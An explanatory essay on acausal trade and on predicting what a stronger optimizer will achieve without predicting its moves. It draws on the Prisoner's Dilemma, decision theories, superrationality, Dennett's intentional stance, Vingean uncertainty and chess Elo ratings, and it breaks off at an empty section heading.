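# Predicting what a stronger optimizer will achieve without predicting its actions

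## Trading with a partner you can only predict

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other, each acting on a prediction of the other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and grew out of a long debate over the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the easiest cases the two agents are copies of each other, so each can infer the other's choice from its own. Cooperation is harder when one agent is a much stronger optimizer than the other. An optimizer is anything that steers events towards some outcomes rather than others, and it is stronger than an observer in a domain if it finds better ways to reach its goal there than the observer can. The weaker agent may then have no idea what the stronger one will do, but still have a fair idea of what it will achieve. Whether anyone could cooperate based on such a limited prediction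 depends on why cooperation without contact requires predictions at all.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted a story for an audience of psychologists. In the version at LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (LessWrong is a discussion forum), two prisoners who cannot communicate face a year in prison each. Either may betray the other, which takes one year off the betrayer's own sentence and adds two to the other's. Betrayal counts as defecting and silence as cooperating. If an outcome is worth three minus the years served, the payoffs are these, with Row's first:

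| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the one-shot game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Repeating the game can change this, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

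A trade can have the same payoffs. In the Encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both keep their caps, each ends up with 1, and if both hand them over, each ends up with 2. If only one hands over a cap, that person ends up with 0 and the other with 3. An ordinary exchange can therefore be a Prisoner's Dilemma when neither side can make sure that the other delivers.

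### How one's own choice can bear on the partner's

An agent who follows causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put such an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does but sits in another room. She sees that she can't change the twin's move and that she gains by defecting whichever move it is, so she defects, and so does the twin.

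Evidential decision theory has the agent judge an act by the results she should expect on learning that she had performed it. Let *p* be the probability that the partner cooperates given that she cooperates, and *q* the probability that the partner cooperates given that she defects. With the payoffs above,

- cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*;
- defecting has an expected payoff of 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*.

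Against a near-perfect twin, with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. If her choice is no evidence about the partner's, *p* and *q* are equal and defecting is worth exactly 1 more, however likely the partner is to cooperate. A causal decision theorist always sets *p* equal to *q*, so for her defecting is always worth more. Cooperating is worth more only if *p* exceeds *q* by a large enough margin, which depends on the payoffs.

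Logical decision theories support cooperation by a different argument. In functional decision theory, the version Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed function. She asks which output would be best, given that everything else computing that function will produce the same output. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the rule as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum, though neither affects the other.

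The evidential and the functional agent both cooperate with a twin, but they disagree about which correlations matter. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard account, the evidential agent abstains, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The functional agent smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on any model of her decision. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a further $1,000 in plain view. The functional agent leaves the $1,000, because the predictor acted on a model of her decision, and that model is in effect another twin. A distant trading partner therefore need not be a copy of the agent, if it has an accurate enough model of her and acts on it.

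These arguments remain disputed. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards an action that any agent is free to take, whatever reasoning leads to it. Logical theories are also incomplete. They have an agent ask what would follow if her decision function had a different output, which is a mathematical impossibility, and according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) no fully satisfactory formal account of such suppositions yet existed. The 2023 paper on causal graphs still lists something like a theory of logical causality as missing. Under causal decision theory, both sides still defect. Acausal trade is open only to agents who treat their own choice as evidence about the partner's choice or as logically linked to it.

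### Superrationality

The best-known early argument for cooperating in the one-shot game comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Two schoolchildren in different counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, without either influencing the other. Hofstadter argued that if reason alone settles what to do in a symmetric game, it must likewise settle it the same way for every player. Then either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and each of them is better off if all cooperate. He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on. They grasp this endless series at once by noticing that their situation is symmetric. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the reasoning back to Anatol Rapoport in the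 1960s, and describes Hofstadter's claim that similar mental ability is enough to support it as controversial, "to say the least".

Hofstadter tested this in 1983 by asking twenty friends for a single move each, to count against all nineteen others. He used real money and steeper payoffs than those above ($3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $5 and $0 when the moves differed). Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. The reasons he reports from the cooperators were different from his own. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

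Twenty friends of one author are weak evidence about people in general, but one reply shows that an accurate forecast need not give a player a reason to cooperate. Scott Buresh took his own mind as a sample of the others, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted that six or seven players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that a defector would earn about three times as much as a cooperator against such a group, and defected. He had assumed that the others' choices would stay the same whatever he decided. In the notation above, he had a good estimate of how often people cooperate and had set *p* equal to *q*.

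### An exchange without contact

Superrational players are alike and face the same choice. According to LessWrong, acausal traders can have different natures and goals, and each needs only an estimate of the probability that the other exists, not direct evidence. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) credits Armstrong with an early toy model of this kind, from 2017, in which players have different goals and are unsure whether the others exist.

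In an example from LessWrong, one agent values time above everything and another values space. The first is in a region with plenty of space and little time, the second is in a region with the opposite, and no signal can pass between the regions. Each therefore has plenty of what the other wants. Suppose the values are the same as in the exchange of caps, so an agent's region is worth 1 to that agent if it pursues its own goal there, and 2 to the other agent if it pursues the other's goal. If both pursue their own goals, each gets 1. If each pursues the other's goal, each gets 2. If only one pursues the other's goal, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, except that the agents will never meet and no goods change hands.

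It may seem odd that an agent should count as a gain something it will never see. The reply at LessWrong is that people do this all the time: they care about suffering in distant countries, and wish that people long dead had suffered less. An agent whose goal concerns the world at large, and not just its own surroundings, can gain from what happens beyond its reach. (An agent that cares only about its own region has no reason to trade in this way.)

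A more serious worry is cheating. Reputation, retaliation and courts can't enforce the trade, so the time-lover could quietly keep its region for itself at the last moment. The usual answer is that a partner who predicts the time-lover well will have predicted this too, and will have kept its own region. That answer depends on the quality of the prediction. If the space-lover has no idea what the time-lover will do, its decision cannot depend on the time-lover's, and the time-lover might as well defect. The time-lover also needs a model of the space-lover. It must know what the space-lover values to know what to offer, and it must have grounds for thinking that the space-lover's cooperation depends on its own. LessWrong accordingly restricts acausal trade to agents who are smart enough to predict each other, and close enough in power that the weaker one has something worth offering the stronger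 one.

### Simulating the partner

The most direct way to predict a partner is to simulate them. A partly serious April Fools' Day post on the blog Slate Star Codex describes two players in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer and a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player thinks of a deal. The other learns of it by running her simulation of him, and decides to accept. He then runs his simulation of her and sees that she accepts and will keep to the deal. Both cooperate without having to trust each other, because each can check what the other will do.

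But the woman simulated in the first player's computer is also running a simulation of the first player. Barasz and colleagues describe this problem for programs that can read each other's source code. A conditional cooperator cooperates if its partner does and otherwise defects. If two such programs, A and B, each run the other to find out what it will do, then A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. The rule "do as the partner does" also doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because two imitators follow it whether they both cooperate or both defect.

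*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program, due to Oesterheld, that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them reaches the ε case and cooperates. Each program above it in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε at 0.05, the chain runs to 19 simulations on average. The program is slightly exposed to defectors. An unconditional defector gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating.

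With three players the trick fails. Each program now has two others to simulate, and each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so there are about 600 simulations ten levels down. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how deep the nesting may go. They also prove that without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that programs reading each other's code can support. Two agents with no contact have no obvious source for such a sequence. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the agents share a device that simulates them both, with further simulations nested inside. The agents cannot tell a simulation from reality, so each has to assume that it is probably in one. Defecting there earns nothing and gives the agents at the level above a reason to defect.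 Both agents can therefore cooperate in equilibrium, but agents in separate regions have no device to share.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can simulate another to find out what it will do, but doing so lowers the simulating player's payoff. In the dilemma here, mutual cooperation gives each side only 1 more than mutual defection, so a simulation that lowers the payoff by more than 1 wipes out the whole gain from the trade.

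A weaker agent cannot run a stronger partner's decision process to predict what the partner will do. Doing so would take all the computation the partner carries out, and if the partner is stronger because it computes more, the weaker agent cannot finish. If the partner is stronger because it has better methods, an agent that could run those methods would not be the weaker one. Oesterheld's repair does not help, because it limits how often the agents run each other but does not reduce the computation needed for each run of the stronger agent. The stronger agent can run the weaker one's decision process, so it may know precisely what the weaker one will do.

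So the weaker agent can't predict its partner's actions, but it may still be able to predict their result, just as someone who can't guess any of the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves can still be confident that he will win. Would predicting only the result be enough for the two agents to cooperate?

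## Predicting the result without the moves

We can be confident that Kasparov will win without knowing how he will play. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained much of the reason in two papers about predicting things by treating them as rational. In the earlier one, he was still trying to predict individual moves.

### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace the currents through the machine until a move comes out. This would work in principle but would take an absurd amount of work. The player could also take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, trusting that the machine won't break down. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to do this. The player's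 best hope is then to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the computer has, and to expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

He doesn't claim that the computer has beliefs in any deeper sense. A player who prefers to talk about its stored information and goal specifications will make the same predictions. But the predictions do depend on what the player ascribes to it. If the computer has the information that its opponent can't see four moves ahead, or can't resist trading knights for bishops, its most rational move may be different.

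The result is an action-level prediction, meaning a prediction of the particular moves an agent will make. Dennett calls such predictions precarious. The player may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or the program may have a flaw. He also mentions in passing that the player may be "not so good as the computer is at generating an optimal move". Knowing more about the computer doesn't remove this last difficulty, because even a player who knows exactly what it is trying to achieve must rely on their own chess skill to find the best move.

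Dennett wrote in 1971 that the predictions came true often enough to be useful. Chess programs have improved a great deal since. People used to describe the early ones much as they would a person, saying for example that a program tended to move its queen a lot. According to a page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, such descriptions stopped working as the programs got better. A human master trying to predict a modern program's next move can only guess which move is best. So Dennett's assumption that the design is optimal has come closer to the truth, and people have become worse at predicting the moves as a result.

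### Mrs. Gardner's telephone call

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) put more weight on coarser predictions. An observer using the intentional stance can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use in a speech, but can be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his own party. In chess, a typical position allows a great many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, so an observer who can't predict the exact move can still rule out most of them.

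Dennett considers it a strength that such predictions leave out how a thing will be done, because a predictor can then combine them into a longer chain. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid KGB agent, everyone would be astonished, but anyone could predict roughly what would follow. The president would meet his cabinet and suspend the secretary pending an investigation, reporters would cover the story, and readers would write to the editor.

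Dennett gives his most vivid illustration in reply to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do, particle by particle, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. They can even predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones average days ahead. Dennett has one of them compete with an Earthling at prediction. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone and hear her side of the conversation. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the car's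 braking at an intersection five miles away, without which it would have hit another car. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling did none of these calculations.

The Earthling's prediction works because it doesn't depend on most of what the Martian calculates. If the other car had not been at the intersection, the driver would not have needed to brake, and he would still have come home. Dennett makes a similar point about a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. Indefinitely many other finger movements and vocal cord vibrations would have placed the same order. A Martian who predicts the actual ones, but doesn't see that the others would have had the same effect, has missed something real about the market. Dennett even says that fatalists are almost right, because some patterns in human affairs reappear after all kinds of disturbance as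 people adjust what they do to get what they want.

The Earthling has made an outcome-level prediction, which uses an agent's goal and competence to predict the kind of end state it will bring about, without predicting its moves. But the man on the telephone isn't a stronger optimizer than the Earthling. She can't predict his route because she doesn't know where he is, which shop he will choose or what the traffic is like. With a map and a seat in the car, she could probably guess most of his turns. Someone watching Kasparov, however, can see the whole board and still can't guess his moves.

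### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this harder case in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He supposes that Kasparov is playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a weak player, and he can guess either man's next move only by looking for the best one he can find, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. He then asks what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and whether that belief might just be ignorance.

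He answers that the belief is a prediction about the final position. He expects it to be a win for Kasparov, not a draw or a win for Mr. G, and he counts resigning as a move into a lost position. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on the class of positions that are wins for Kasparov. Both that class and the class of positions that would prove him wrong are vast.

A prediction can be correct but uninformative. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Someone could say that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. But everyone already knew that, and the person chose the belief and desire to fit. In contrast, learning that Kasparov is better than Mr. G. changes what someone expects, and the claim might turn out to be false.

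Yudkowsky then imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each intersection he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. But he is confident that they will reach the airport, or he wouldn't have got into the car with a flight to catch. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to make a completely different series of turns. He doesn't even need to know where they are starting from. He does need to know three things:

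- The friend wants him to catch his flight.
- The friend is a good enough planner to get him there.
- The friend knows enough about the city.

The friend's knowledge of the city is a relation between the two, and Yudkowsky can believe in it without knowing the name of a single street. More generally, the inputs to an outcome-level prediction are the agent's goal, its competence, and the fit between that competence and its surroundings. If any of them is missing, the prediction changes. A friend who secretly wanted him to miss the flight could plan just as well, and he should then expect to miss it. A friend who had moved to the city last week might mean well and get lost. (How an observer comes to know such things is a further question, though a track record is an obvious place to look.)

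### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Yudkowsky found it remarkable that anyone could predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict any step along the way. Several readers replied that this happens all the time, including with processes nobody would call intelligent.

One commenter on a 2012 thread discussing *Belief in Intelligence* pointed to coin tosses. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can be confident that many tosses will come out close to half heads. That is true, but the prediction about the total follows from the predictions about the tosses. Someone who gives every toss an even chance of heads, and knows that the tosses don't affect each other, can calculate without assuming any goal that 1,000 tosses will almost certainly produce between 450 and 550 heads. The prediction also excludes very little, because nearly all possible sequences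 of 1,000 tosses have about half heads. A reader of the original post objected on similar grounds to calling the growth of entropy an optimization process, since entropy grows towards a very large class of states, while an optimizer aims at a small one. Kasparov's victory over the grandmaster Mr. G is different, because he would win no more often than Mr. G if both picked their moves at random.

Yudkowsky himself considered predictions that skip the steps. If a coin on a table starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and we can work this out without imagining each turn. But the same reasoning also tells us what the coin will show after thirty-seven minutes, whereas his model of the drive to the airport doesn't predict the intermediate points.

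A reader then challenged his claim that precise predictions about the solar system require running a model forward step by step. The reader wrote that astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be without tracing its path, by working out the parameters of its orbit around the sun and adjusting for the pull of other bodies. The reader overstated this, since the most precise modern tables of planetary positions do come from running the equations forward. In any case, the distinction still holds, because the same parameters give the asteroid's position on every date in between.

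The pinball is a better objection. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, so its path is unpredictable beyond about twelve bounces. Yet everyone knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and one of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether gravity was therefore a genius.

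Others answered that we do predict the pinball's path, but so quickly that we don't notice. From nearly every point the ball is likely to go down, then down again, until it can't go any further. If something blocks the hole, the same reasoning gives a different resting place. One reader argued that an observer who knows the chances for each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but an observer who knows the chances for each of Kasparov's moves can't work out who will win without also knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. Another noted that gravity doesn't make water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, whereas a chess player who sacrifices a queen does something very similar.

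The thermostat is the hardest of these cases to dismiss. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader who raised this saw nothing mysterious in it or in the drive to the airport. The system selects its actions to produce the result, so someone who knows that it can do this doesn't need to know which actions it will take.

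A thermostat steers the room towards one temperature, so it counts as an optimizer. As with the drive, the prediction depends on the temperature setting and on having a working heater powerful enough for the room. But the thermostat isn't stronger than the people who use it. Anyone who knows the room's temperature at a given moment can predict perfectly whether the heating will be on. Only the weather and the guests are hard to predict. Like the friend at the wheel and the man on the telephone, the thermostat is unpredictable because it responds to things the observer doesn't know. Kasparov is unpredictable even to someone who has all the same information about the position.

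### Vinge's principle

You would need to play chess as well as Kasparov to predict his moves exactly. Vinge's principle is that if you could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do in a domain, you would be as smart as it is there. If you always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, would move next, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as Deep Blue.

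The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, quotes his account of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The law, as Yudkowsky rephrased it, is that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can cheat a little by picking only puzzles that the character can solve, planting the means of solving them in earlier chapters, or decreeing that a plan that merely sounds clever will work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes it easier to write a character who thinks faster than the author than one who thinks better.

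Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Most adults can find the best move at noughts and crosses, so a superior intelligence could not beat them by finding a better one. The principle is about what a predictor can do with the computation it actually has. A reader of the entry objected that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue by doing all its computations on paper, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search.

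It also applies one domain at a time. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't foresee what a chess program will do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over.

Under this principle, the weaker side can still know something about the moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky lists what he could predict about Kasparov while playing two games of chess a year himself. Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn than his king's knight's pawn, and he won't make a move that lets Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. He probably won't leave his queen where Yudkowsky can take it, though he might have a reason to that Yudkowsky hasn't seen. To predict Kasparov exactly, one would have to be as good at chess and also predict his mistakes, which is a problem of psychology.

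Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being less sure of a smarter agent's actions while being more sure of their result. An observer's belief about who will win isn't contained in their beliefs about the moves, as the example of a second chess player shows.

### RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who plays against Deep Blue and, on each turn, assigns a probability to every move it might make. Her probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that the moves she rates at 10 percent happen about one time in ten. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, she can be calibrated simply by giving each one 5 percent, because exactly one of the 20 will happen. A better judge of chess is also calibrated, but gives high probabilities to some moves and low ones to others.

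Suppose a chess player assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves in each position. RandomBlue is a player that draws its moves at random from her probabilities. If she thinks Deep Blue has a 30 percent chance of moving its bishop in some position, RandomBlue will move the bishop there 30 percent of the time. She therefore has exactly the same forecast for either opponent's next move in any position, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky described an earlier version based on his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. He concluded that it would play far worse than Kasparov, because Kasparov would always make the best move he could see, while the randomized player would make that move only some of the time.

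The observer also reacts to a surprising move in opposite ways, depending on which opponent made it. Deep Blue makes a move only if it rated that move above all the others, including the one she thought best. If it makes a move she considered unlikely, she should suspect that the move is better than she realized and expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move from the same position, she learns only that an unlikely number came up, so she still thinks the move is bad and expects to win sooner.

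The comparison with pinball fails here. Someone who knows the probabilities for each bounce can combine them to forecast where the ball will end up. If the observer combines her probabilities for each of Deep Blue's moves, she forecasts a win for herself, because those probabilities describe a game against RandomBlue. To forecast the real game, she has to add that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. According to Arbital, her beliefs about the moves and the result disagree only because she can't work out everything that follows from what she knows. With unlimited computing power, she could calculate the consequences of every move herself, and the two would agree.

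One of Yudkowsky's readers found a contradiction in his claim that the random opponent would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make. If Kasparov would never make them, a careful guesser should give them a probability of zero, and the random opponent would never make them either. Yudkowsky's "never" was too strong, but his argument holds without it. Suppose that a weak player can't tell apart a hundred positions in which Kasparov might sacrifice his queen, and that the sacrifice works in five of them. The weak player rightly gives it a 5 percent chance each time. Kasparov makes the sacrifice in the five positions where it works. The random opponent makes it about as often, but in positions picked by chance, so it nearly always loses its queen for nothing.

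Randomness alone therefore doesn't make RandomBlue weak. Another reader imagined a player that draws its moves from Kasparov's estimates of what he would do, and expected it to be extremely strong. Kasparov's estimates contain his knowledge of which sacrifices work, which the weak player's estimates lack.

### What knowing more is worth

An inequality from decision theory explains why better-informed choices lead to better results, even for an observer who can't predict the choices. Let U be the payoff of an option, which depends on facts that the chooser may or may not know. An uninformed chooser has to pick an option without knowing these facts. The most she can get on average is the highest expected payoff of any single option, written max E[U], where E stands for the average over all the ways the facts might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. A fully informed chooser learns the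 payoffs first and takes the largest, so she gets E[max U] on average. Then

E[max U] ≥ max E[U].

Whatever the facts are, the largest available payoff is at least as large as the payoff of any given option. The same is therefore true on average, so E[max U] is at least the expected payoff of every option, including the one with the highest expected payoff. E[max U] equals that highest expected payoff only if one option is best or tied for best whatever the facts are. Noughts and crosses against a competent adult is an example, because a player who already knows the best move gains nothing from more knowledge.

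Suppose there are two options. The safe one always gives 5. The risky one gives 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 3.

An uninformed chooser takes the safe option and gets 5. An informed chooser takes the risky option whenever it would yield 10 and the safe one otherwise, and averages 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. An observer who doesn't know whether the risky option will yield 10 can predict only that the informed chooser will take it with probability 0.3. RandomBlue's counterpart takes the risky option at random 30 percent of the time and averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4.

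| | Chance of taking the risky option | Average payoff | Expected payoff after taking the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed chooser** | 30% | 6.5 | 10 |
| **Random chooser** | 30% | 4.4 | 3 |
| **Best uninformed chooser** | 0% | 5 | (never takes it) |

The observer makes the same forecast of what the informed chooser and the random chooser will do, but expects the informed chooser to get 2.1 more. The random chooser does even worse than the uninformed one, just as RandomBlue plays worse than the observer whose guesses it uses.

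The last column of the table shows what the observer expects after the chooser surprises her by taking the risky option. If the chooser is random, she learns nothing about whether the option will pay, so she expects 3. If the chooser is informed, she can be certain that it will pay 10, because otherwise the chooser would have taken the safe option. She infers this from the choice, without examining the option herself.

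So far the observer can guess the informed chooser's action fairly well, since "safe" will be right 70 percent of the time, but that changes with more options. Suppose there are ten risky options, each of which independently pays 10 with probability 0.3, and the informed chooser picks at random among those that pay. All ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so she gets 10 about 97 percent of the time and averages about 9.86. But she takes any particular risky option only about 9.7 percent of the time, so the observer's best guess at her action will be wrong more than nine times in ten. This is a small example of Vingean uncertainty, since adding options has made her action much harder to predict and her payoff much easier to predict. A random chooser with the same frequencies would average only about 3.06, because it almost always takes a risky option without knowing whether it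 will pay.

Fewer options are enough if the informed chooser needs only one to succeed. With five risky options, at least one succeeds 83 percent of the time. The airport drive is somewhat like this. There are many routes, and the driver needs to find only one that is clear, while most passengers don't know which ones are.

Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) builds a formal version of the intentional stance around the observer's inference. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob's choices if, on learning what Bob would choose, she would choose the same. Demski thinks we perceive agency when something is better at some task than we are. A reader objected that children are plainly agents, even though adults do nearly everything better. Demski replied that children pursue their own goals in ways that surprise him often enough to count, and that one can also judge agency from the standpoint of an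 observer with less data or less time to think. The definition seems to fit a stronger optimizer better than it fits agents in general.

Another reader showed that Alice's trust isn't always transitive. Suppose she is guessing the result of a hidden coin toss. Zoe sees the coin and reports it correctly 99 percent of the time, while Yan does so 75 percent of the time. Xavier reports only whether Zoe has made a mistake. If Alice hears from Zoe and Yan, she should side with Zoe. If she hears from Yan and Xavier, she should side with Yan, because Xavier's report is no help without Zoe's. But if she hears from Zoe and Xavier, and Xavier reports a mistake, she should guess the opposite of Zoe's report. An observer with private information about a stronger optimizer's errors can therefore do better than trusting its choice, even if the optimizer is far more reliable than she is.

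For Alice to hand her decisions over to Bob, she must also be sure that he wants what she wants, as noted in another comment on Demski's post. The inequality has the same limitation, because it covers only the chooser's own payoffs. The better Kasparov is at finding strong moves, the worse his opponent does. The passenger can expect to reach the airport because the driver wants to get him there. If the driver wanted him to miss his flight, the passenger would be better off with a less competent driver.

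The proof also assumes that the options stay the same when the chooser becomes informed. That is reasonable for sealed boxes, but other people may change what they offer her. One of Yudkowsky's readers noted that someone facing a possibly better-informed opponent may have to refuse some bets to avoid losing money. Such refusals can hurt both sides. Suppose two people would both benefit from agreeing to share the costs if either falls ill. If one learns that the other has already seen her test results, he may back out. Before looking, she would have had better prospects if she had chosen not to. Knowing more can lower what the chooser can expect only when the other party acts on a prediction of her.

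## What the prediction rests on and where it fails

Yudkowsky's passenger took for granted his friend's goal, planning ability and knowledge of the city. In practice, an observer needs evidence for each. Evidence of competence is often easy to find, though it can mislead, and evidence about goals is harder to find.

### Track records

Chess keeps the most careful record of competence. A player's Elo rating is a number computed from the results of their past games. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

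E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 1,000 gives 0.997. After each game, a player who did better than the formula expected gains points and one who did worse loses them, so a rating that forecasts badly tends to correct itself.

The formula predicts results without any information about moves, even for players who have never met. If Ann leads Ben by 400 points and Ben leads Cho by 400, then Ann leads Cho by 800, and her expected score against Cho is 0.99. This assumes that a single scale measures skill, so that anyone who usually beats the better of two players will also usually beat the worse one.

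Before the 2026 world championship match, Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке* gave the ratings as 2782 for the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, and 2710 for the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju. A 72-point lead gives an expected score of 0.60 per game, or about 4.2 points from seven games. Sindarov had 4.5 points after seven games, with two wins and no losses, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). Seven games are too few to test the formula, which uses only the difference in ratings. Gukesh had won the title two years earlier, but he was the lower-rated player because he had played badly for most of 2026. His rating reflected those results but not their cause, and it could not show whether he was about to recover.

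A rating only summarizes past games. It forecasts well when the next game resembles them, with the same rules, similar time limits and similar opponents.

### Design and selection

Someone who has never seen an agent perform may still know how it came to be. An engineer who knew how many positions Deep Blue could examine in a second had reason to expect strong play before its first game. But engineers learned from watching other programs play that searching more positions makes a program stronger, so this evidence partly depends on track records too.

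Dennett considered how we could predict creatures whose design we don't know. Suppose we find things on a distant planet that move about, multiply, and decay, but are otherwise as unlike us as possible. If natural selection has been at work, he argued, the creatures must respond to at least some common events in ways that help them propagate. We can study what threatens and sustains them, work out which goals and information would serve them best, and then predict what they will do. He admitted that the method is circular, because we infer the creatures' desires from their actions by assuming certain beliefs, and their beliefs by assuming certain desires. The only constraints on these inferences are the creatures' survival needs, the regularities in their behavior, and the assumption that evolution has designed them well.

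The philosopher Stephen Stich attacks that last assumption in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). He points out that selection favors useful beliefs, and false beliefs are sometimes more useful than true ones. An animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous will be wrong most of the time, but it may do very well if there is plenty else to eat. Selection can also favor invalid reasoning that usually gives the right answer. Dennett could define rational behavior as whatever selection favors, but then we would need to study the creature's body, surroundings and history in detail to find out what is rational for it, and the intentional stance was supposed to spare us that work.

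Stich's objection is weaker against a prediction about results. The overcautious animal is mistaken about food, but the prediction that it will survive and breed is usually right. Selection is good evidence that a creature can achieve what it was selected for in the conditions where it was selected, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

### When the stronger side does not win

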